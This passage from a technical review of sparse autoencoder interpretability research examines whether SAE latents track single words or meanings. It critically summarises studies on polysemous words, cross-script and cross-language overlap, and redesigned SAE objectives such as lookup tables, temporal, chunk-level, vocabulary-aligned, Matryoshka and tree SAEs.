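Ma and colleagues also calculated each candidate's token concentration, the share of its activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model and layer, 30% to 52% of the candidates from s1K and 63% to 78% of those from General Inquiry had a concentration above 0.5.

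A latent that fires only on forms of "snake" has a concentration of 1, and so does one that fires equally on 30 reptile names, although the second is much closer to a concept. The measure can show that a latent relies on a limited vocabulary, but not that it relies on one word.

It also conflicts with the results of the injection test. Candidates from General Inquiry had higher concentration than those from s1K, yet injection affected fewer of them on average (70%, compared with 78%). This may be because the General Inquiry passages often repeat phrases such as "First, I need to". A latent that responds to context would then keep firing on the same few tokens because the text contains little else.

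### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the word "wait" more readily than the reasoning that accompanies it. In their model, each activation from reasoning text has two parts. The cue, such as "wait", always adds the same direction with strength a. The reasoning adds a different random mixture of k − 1 other directions each time, with overall strength b, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The k directions are orthogonal and the dictionary has one latent for each, so without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct every activation perfectly.

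With a penalty of weight λ, the best solution reduces the size of every latent's activation by λ/2 and sets any smaller ones to zero. The cue loses only λ/2. The reasoning is spread so thinly that its strength in any one direction is typically about b/√(k − 1), so with enough directions almost all of it falls below the cutoff. The theorem says that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

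b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. Under the exact expression behind the bound, about 42% of the reasoning's squared length survives if the reasoning is spread over 4 directions, but only about 0.2% survives if it is spread over 100. A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK, because K latents can't cover variation across many more directions than K. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to imply another.

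The model is highly simplified, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. It assumes a fixed, ideal dictionary and doesn't describe how an SAE learns one. Real feature directions overlap, and the variation in real reasoning is unlikely to be evenly random.

The most important assumption is that the reasoning part averages to zero, so different examples of reasoning share no direction. If a model did have one direction active in all reasoning, or in every description of a snake, the sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours any stable, one-dimensional feature, whether it represents a word or a meaning. Tests are needed to show whether language models represent meanings this way.

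### One word with several meanings

Words with more than one sense are natural examples of the same token with different meanings. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with "space" in a jungle clearing and between someone's teeth, and different meanings in the other half, as when one of the sentences is about outer space. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent fired most strongly on the word in both sentences. It should be the same latent when the meanings match and a different one when they don't. If the strongest latent depended only on the word, the SAE would fail every pair with different meanings.

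In Minegishi and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 Small, two latents distinguish two meanings of "space". In the astronaut sentence, the strongest latent promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the gap between teeth, another latent promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the strongest latent promotes "oons", "istics", "oon" and "park". All four are endings that turn "ball" into another word ("balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark"), so this latent more likely follows the spelling, although Minegishi and colleagues interpret "park" as related to a social gathering.

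From about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward, a word's different meanings more often had different strongest latents. This makes sense if attention gradually adds information from the rest of the sentence. But Minegishi and colleagues warn that an SAE whose latents fire at random would do extremely well on this measure, since its strongest latent would almost always differ. Reconstruction also got worse in the deeper layers, so noise could explain part of the improvement. By default, they also trained their SAEs on sentences from the same dataset as the test, so the results may be less representative of public SAEs.

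The test considers only the strongest latent, so it can record a failure even when the dictionary has separated the two meanings. For example, "space" might activate a strong latent for the word in every sentence and a weaker latent for astronomy only in the sentence about astronauts.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similar the activations of a model's own neurons were for two different meanings of the same word, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money, and for two synonyms. In all nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

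The word's advantage shrinks in later layers. Ait Hou and Hwa express it as a fraction of the difference in similarity between the most similar pairs (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning). In GPT-2, this fraction falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the model doesn't just inherit the effect from its token embeddings. But their criterion for this conclusion is a fraction higher than that of the embeddings alone (0.71 to 0.88), and GPT-2's later layers are far below that. The results fit better with a signal that starts in the embedding and fades as context accumulates.

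They also examined public SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Of the latents active on words with several senses, 18% to 36% responded about equally to two senses of a word, depending on the layer and dictionary. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as wide gave almost the same result, so extra width doesn't automatically separate the senses.

These percentages don't count token-aligned latents, though. One of the latents involved responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent that fires that often can't identify any particular word, although Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form.

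*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives clearer examples of latents that activate on a word regardless of its meaning. In an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Large, one latent activates on "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". Another activates on "let" whether it makes a suggestion, changes the subject or gives permission. In Gemma-2-9B, one latent activates on "cookies" for both the kind people bake and the kind websites store. When Levinson changed the training objective, the new SAEs had separate latents for these uses, so the models' activations must already have contained the distinctions. Levinson found these examples by searching for latents that had split, so they don't show how common such latents are.

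### One meaning in several wordings

The reverse test looks for latents that respond to the same meaning in different words. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained SAEs on the outputs of individual attention heads in LLaMA3-8B, using prompts that contained examples of a class but never its name. They then gave the model the class name alone and compared the 32 latents that activated most strongly with the 32 that fired most often on examples of the class. The two sets shared 25 latents for reptiles, 23 for fish, 22 for birds and 15 for mammals.

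These SAEs were trained without the word "reptile", so they couldn't have learned a latent for it as a word. The overlap is therefore good evidence for latents that link words by meaning. But according to the paper's appendix, the animal examples are species names, not passages that merely imply an animal. The link could come largely from similar embeddings, which also seem to explain why the "Parks" latent in GPT-2's first layer fires on "Recreation". The paper also doesn't compare "reptile" with, say, examples of birds, so many of the 25 shared latents might respond to any animal.

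A classification test partly answers this second objection. Using SAE latents, the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B assigned 92% of the animals to the correct class out of six, so some of the latents must distinguish between classes. When the test used four fruits and real descriptions, such as the fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity, the best head was right 64% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because Saurez and colleagues report only the best of many heads. In GPT-2 Small, the best heads scored 27% and 31% on the same tests, not far above chance, so the smaller model shows little sign of such latents.

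Serbian allows a stricter test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the same sentence can have different tokens but exactly the same words and meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) ran 30 sentences in both alphabets through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which latents were active at the last token. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active for both texts divided by the number active for either. The overlap averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Between the two versions of a sentence, it rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

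*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) also changed the language and the wording. It compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases, using dictionaries for every layer of Gemma-3-27B. The overlap index averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Only 10 to 20 latents were active at a time in these dictionaries. If each sentence activates 15, an index of 0.39 means that the two share about eight, while 0.13 means they share three or four. Spelling can't explain this difference, so it is the strongest evidence here that SAEs learn conceptual latents.

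The comparison doesn't show what share of a dictionary's latents are conceptual, because both studies look only at the last token, which in many sentences is presumably a full stop. By then the model has read the whole sentence, and latents for individual words have mostly fired at earlier positions. A dictionary could therefore have thousands of token-aligned latents that don't affect the result.

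Karne also followed individual latents that had labels describing content and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents failed to fire on an English paraphrase 15% of the time at layer 16 and 7% at layer 53. They failed to fire on the Serbian versions more often, 21% of the time at layer 16 and 30% at layer 53. For example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

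Most of these latents still fired after a paraphrase, while all of Ma and colleagues' candidates failed on at least some. Karne chose latents that had already responded to the same meaning in two languages, whereas in Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini kept rewriting passages until a latent stopped firing. The subject matter also differs, and a topic like sport is probably easier to represent with one stable direction than reasoning is. Even when a latent misses a sentence, the dictionary may still have captured the meaning, because a related latent could have fired instead, as happens in feature absorption.

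## Dictionaries trained to contain fewer or more of them

If the training objective helps to produce token-aligned latents, changing the objective should change how many there are. Several groups have trained SAEs with altered objectives, mostly to get more latents that represent meanings, and their results also test this prediction. The language model stays the same throughout, so any difference must come from the SAE or its training data.

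### A lookup vector for every token

*Tokenized SAEs* adds one term to the decoder:

â = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token, and W_lookup is a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE gets t directly from the tokenizer, and the encoder is unchanged. If latents for common words exist because they are an efficient way to reconstruct those words, a lookup vector that does this without activating any latents should make them unnecessary.

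Dooms and Wilhelm started each vector in the lookup table at half the activation that its token produces on its own and let training adjust it. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active latents, for example 30 instead of 40. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final performance 6 to 10 times sooner. In Pythia-1.4B, running the model on reconstructed activations worsened its predictions, and the table reduced this harm by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20, although these SAEs had little training.

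Some of this gain may come from extra capacity. L0 doesn't count the lookup vector, although one is active on every token. For GPT-2, the lookup table holds 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each, about twice as many numbers as the encoder and decoder of these 12,288-latent SAEs combined. But extra capacity wouldn't by itself explain a change in what the latents respond to.

When Dooms and Wilhelm ran every vocabulary token through the model on its own, fewer than 5% of their SAE's latents responded strongly to any of them. In the public GPT-2 dictionary for the same layer, 76% of latents responded to at least one. The public dictionary is twice as wide and the thresholds may differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. A better comparison is with an ordinary TopK SAE trained the same way. Its encoder weights were much closer to the activations of single tokens than those of the version with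 a lookup table. The table was the only difference, so this is good evidence that ordinary SAEs learn many word latents because the loss rewards them for reconstructing common words.

It is less clear that better latents replaced the token-aligned ones. Dooms and Wilhelm used Anthropic's rubric to rate 20 latents from each of five SAEs for consistency and complexity, without knowing which SAE each latent came from.

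| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rose by 1.8 points for the ReLU SAE and 1.3 for the TopK SAE. But the public dictionary, which has no lookup table, scored 2.5. If ratings within a group vary by about one point, the difference between two averages of 20 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the advantage over the public dictionary could be chance. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary. They also report that a mistake kept the lookup table of their ReLU SAE from training. If this was the SAE they rated, even a fixed table raised complexity.

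They also list what the first 25 or so latents of the TopK version respond to. Only one follows the theme of a whole passage, film plots. Many of the others respond to pairs of words such as "shown that" and "found that", pieces of words, or patterns like a number followed by "feet". Another latent in the same dictionary still fires on "board" and " Board", and also on " Commission" and " Council". The lookup table seems to have replaced many latents for single words with latents for short phrases, as we would expect from the frequency account, since common phrases are the next most frequent thing in the text after single words.

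### Codes shared by neighbouring tokens

A topic usually lasts for many tokens, while a word takes up only one or a few. In "The snake slid under the porch", a latent for the word "snake" fires at one position, but a latent for wildlife could stay active for the whole sentence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* uses this difference. It sets aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and trains with the loss

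L = ‖a − â_high‖² + ‖a − â‖² + L_contrast

where â_high is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone. The last term takes N pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. If zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the high-level activations on the two tokens of pair i, and s is cosine similarity, it equals

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens of each pair swapped.

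With two pairs, the expression is 0.31 if each token's high-level activations are identical to its neighbour's and unrelated to the other text's. It is 0.69 if they resemble neither, as happens when every high-level latent responds to a single word. It is also 0.69 if the activations are the same everywhere, so constant activations don't lower the loss.

The main tests used SAEs with 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and both had an automatic interpretability score of 0.83. Classifiers trained on latent activations over exam questions did better with the new SAE at identifying a question's subject and at telling which question a token came from, and about as well at identifying parts of speech.

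Changing the dictionary split and the training objective affected what these latents represent, as expected. In Pythia-160M, enlarging the high-level part from 20% to 50% of the dictionary raised accuracy on the source question by 9 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 8 points. Replacing the contrastive term with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours lowered accuracy on the source question by 10 points and on the subject by 7 points.

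However, the dictionary may contain just as many word latents as before. The loss doesn't discourage them in the other 80% of the dictionary, where latents have to reconstruct whatever the high-level ones leave out. One of the paper's measures is how sharply activations change from token to token, with lower scores for smoother latents. In Gemma, the high-level latents scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15, but the whole dictionary averaged 0.13, the same as the ordinary SAE. This suggests that the method mainly sorted the latents into smoother and less smooth groups, rather than making them smoother overall.

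The sorting isn't perfect either. The machine-written labels for the new latents include "the word the" and "words related to Colorado or colon". Colorado and colon share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning. The latent with that second label is number 2,322 of about 16,000, which places it among the high-level ones if the numbering follows the paper's convention.

Wang and colleagues independently trained an SAE of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and included it in their census of latents. A concept or function explained 16.8% of its latents, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. So the contrastive term did not increase the share of conceptual latents, at least by this census.

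Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, also call their method a Temporal SAE, but theirs uses an attention layer to predict as much of each activation as it can from earlier tokens, and a sparse code represents only the remainder. In ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the seven occurrences of "and" in a short story had similar codes wherever they appeared. The predicted part of the new code instead grouped tokens by the event they belonged to.

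Lubana and colleagues divided the model's activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how similar each code was to each half. The sparse part of the new code had a similarity of 0.75 to the quickly changing half, compared with 0.54 for ordinary SAEs. Its latents are probably tied more closely to single words than ordinary ones, although this measure doesn't show how many are word latents.

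### Averages over a span of text

Wang and colleagues made a larger change by no longer encoding tokens one at a time. They cut documents into neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran each chunk through the model separately, and averaged its activations:

μ = (1/L) Σ hₜ

where L is the number of tokens in the chunk and hₜ is the activation at token t. Their Mean-Chunk SAE receives this average and reconstructs it. Cross-Chunk receives the average of one chunk and predicts that of its neighbour, in either direction. Joint-Chunk does both, usually with a quarter as much weight on the neighbour.

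Averaging removes most of the benefit of a latent for a single word. The billion training tokens made about five million chunks, so a typical chunk has about 200 tokens. A word that occurs once in such a chunk adds 1/200 of its vector to the average. Because the reconstruction loss is a squared distance, leaving the word out increases the loss by about 1/40,000 as much as it would at the word's own position. A topic that runs through the whole chunk keeps its full strength. Very common words like "the" add a lot to the average, but add a similar amount to every chunk, so the decoder's bias can supply most of it.

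The table compares the chunk-level SAEs with the two kinds that encode single tokens. All had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same text.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Temporal | Best reported chunk-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level latents in the census | 17.2% | 16.8% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Backtracking detected without cue words | under 5% | under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Matching passage found in the top five | below 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |

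The judge in the census wasn't told which SAE a latent came from. With 1,000 latents per SAE, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the doubling. But the latents that fail the census include those for phrases, names and markup as well as token-aligned ones. The whole group shrank from about 83% to 65%, and the token-aligned part could have shrunk by more or less.

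The judge may also have had more trouble with token-level latents, because it read whole passages without activation strengths. A pattern that depends on one position is probably harder to recognise that way than one that runs through the whole passage.

For the backtracking test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote passages in which someone revises an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. Wang and colleagues used some of these to find the latent in each SAE that best detected backtracking. They then tested it on 100 other passages, rewritten to keep the change of plan but remove the usual cue words, such as "wait". They had set each latent's threshold so that it would fire on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A recall below 5% therefore means that the token-level latents fired on the rewritten passages about as rarely as on ordinary text.

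This test was harder for the token-level SAEs than for the chunk-level ones. The rewritten passages excluded the standard cue words and the words on which the token-level latents had fired in the originals, but the rewriting didn't target whatever had triggered the chunk-level latents. The test shows that the token-level latents depended on certain words, but it doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. On the original passages, with their cues intact, the Temporal SAE had the best recall.

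Backtracking may also be an unusually favourable case. Wang and colleagues tested four other kinds of reasoning, including planning and causal explanation. They summarised the results for all five by averaging recall on passages without cue words and the share of passages correctly rejected when they had cue words but no reasoning. A latent that never fired would score 50%, with zero recall and perfect rejection. Joint-Chunk SAEs that gave more weight to the neighbouring chunk scored between 59% and 64%, compared with 46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for Temporal. The Joint-Chunk SAEs therefore did better than the other two, but were only 9 to 14 percentage points above a latent that never fires.

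The retrieval test used an SAE's activations to identify which of 749 passages came from the same document as a given passage. All candidates were the same length, and the two matching passages shared at most 10% of their words. Random guessing would put the right passage in the top five less than 1% of the time. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because its training task, predicting the neighbouring chunk, is very similar to the test. The 64.1% for Temporal is more surprising. It means that averaging the latents of an SAE trained on single tokens over a passage captures much of the information about the passage's topic.

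Mean-Chunk explains about 94% of the variance in its averages, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would reconstruct the activation at a particular token. Mean-Chunk also can't show which word in a passage made a latent fire. Averaging removes most of the information about individual words from the training data, so it's unsurprising that fewer latents represent them. The experiment shows that word latents depend on encoding tokens one at a time. The lookup table tests the objective more cleanly, because the SAE still receives and reconstructs the same activations.

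### Latents tied to the vocabulary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, tried to make latents more token-aligned, so that each would come with a name. They added a term that pulls every decoder direction dᵢ towards the nearest token embedding:

L = ‖a − â‖² − λ (1/m) Σᵢ max_v cos(dᵢ, w_v)

Here m is the number of latents and w_v is the embedding of token v. After training, each latent is named after its nearest token. The TopK SAEs had 32 latents active at a time and as many latents as there are tokens in the vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2 small).

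Zhang and colleagues call a latent aligned if its cosine similarity with the nearest embedding is at least 0.8. In GPT-2, between 89% and 94% of latents were aligned in layers 0 to 10, and 68.5% were in the last layer. No latent in ordinary SAEs of the same size reached 0.8. Both kinds of SAE explained 96.5% of the variance on average, and the model predicted equally well with either SAE's reconstructions. With a stronger pull toward the embeddings, 92.8% of latents were aligned in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but fewer were aligned in the middle layers, and the final layer was unstable.

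This could mean that activations are largely made of vocabulary directions that ordinary SAEs fail to find, or that most of the dictionary could change without affecting reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss affects only active latents. If a latent never fires, only the new term acts on it, so its direction can settle on an embedding. Zhang and colleagues calculate alignment over the whole dictionary, including any latents that never fire.

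Several details suggest that there are many such latents:

- In the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, most latents had a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.2 with their nearest embedding. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 50,257 random vectors, so many of these latents may have barely moved from their random starting points.
- With λ at 0.0001, the new term is tiny compared with the reconstruction loss, so it should mainly move latents that the reconstruction doesn't depend on.
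- In the first layer of Llama, 119,016 aligned latents share 77,371 names, or 60.3% of the vocabulary. If each latent had landed on a token at random, the expected figure would be 60.5%. In GPT-2, the names cover 53% to 56% of the vocabulary, slightly less than random assignment would give.

Still, some of the aligned latents fire on suitable words. For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, Zhang and colleagues picked out the aligned latent that stood out most at each position. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, these latents had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner". But it is unclear how much of the reconstruction comes from aligned latents. The 6% to 11% of latents that are not aligned number between 3,000 and 5,500, which might be enough to produce most of it. Deleting all the aligned latents and measuring the reconstruction again would show how much they contribute.

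Zhang and colleagues also trained a version whose decoder directions were exactly the token embeddings. It did worse than always predicting the average activation, which suggests that activations contain much that embeddings can't express. But the equation for this version has no bias term, so it had no simple way to supply the average activation, which may explain some of the failure.

The method shows that the training objective alone can bring a decoder direction close to a token embedding, so this closeness is weak evidence that the model represents the word in that direction. Zhang and colleagues claim only geometric alignment, not a causal interpretation of the names.

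### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

Some redesigned SAEs leave word latents in place but are meant to stop them from absorbing more general features. Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries for this, with each larger dictionary containing the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up their errors.

The two-latent example from the proof of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the inner dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the outer one. On " short", the activation is f₁ + f₂, but the inner dictionary reconstructs only (1 − δ)f₁, where δ is the degree of absorption. Its squared error is 1 + δ², so absorption now makes the inner reconstruction worse. The sparsity penalty still falls by λδ, and the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the best solution absorbs 5% of the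 general feature instead of all of it.

Real Matryoshka SAEs fall well short of this. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports a full absorption rate of 25% for a Matryoshka SAE and 28% for its own method, which uses a similar nested loss. Nesting doesn't remove word latents either. On a text spliced from Latin, genetics and religious passages, one of the Matryoshka SAE's five most active latents was for the word "the".

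Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, added an explicit hierarchy to the nested loss. Training assigns latents to more general "parent" latents, and a latent can fire only when its parent does:

fᵢ* = fᵢ if the parent fires, and 0 otherwise

If the parent of "short" is "starts with S", the latent for "short" can fire only when the "starts with S" latent also fires, so full absorption is impossible. But each latent has only one parent, so a latent for "snake" whose parent is "reptile" could still absorb "starts with S".

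In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption rates, both lower than a TopK SAE's. The Tree SAE also had the best reconstruction. Its main drawback is that many of its latents never fire. Its hierarchy also isn't always meaningful. In one case, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly on political text, which was enough for a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" to count as its child. Cao and colleagues found that child latents fire together less than 3% of the time on average.

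### Where the word information goes

None of these methods changes the language model, so the activation at " snake" contains as much information about the word as before. Any SAE that has to reconstruct this activation must carry that information somewhere in its code. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, both groups of latents probably carry it. Tests with classifiers showed that information about parts of speech is spread equally between the two groups, and the high-level latents also have to reconstruct the activation on their own. The method of Lubana and colleagues seems to concentrate the information in the sparse part of the code. Only the chunk-level SAEs drop much of it, because they train on averages that contain little about any one word.

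In *Tokenized SAEs*, much of the information moves to the lookup table. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated how much of each token's activation, measured without context, the table holds after training. They found about 60% in the middle layers of GPT-2 and 50% in the later ones, and 45% and 40% in Pythia-1.4B. All four are close to the starting point of 50%. The rest must come from the latents or the bias. The bias can supply the part of the activation that is common to all tokens, so the figures don't show how much information about individual words remains in the latents.

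Keeping this information in a table usefully separates what the word alone contributes from what depends on context, but it could also make absorption worse. The lookup vector for " snake" can supply everything the word usually carries, including its first letter and perhaps "reptile". A general latent for reptiles would then add little by firing on " snake", so it might not fire, and the same could happen for every other token in the vocabulary. Running the first-letter absorption test on an SAE with a lookup table would show whether this happens.
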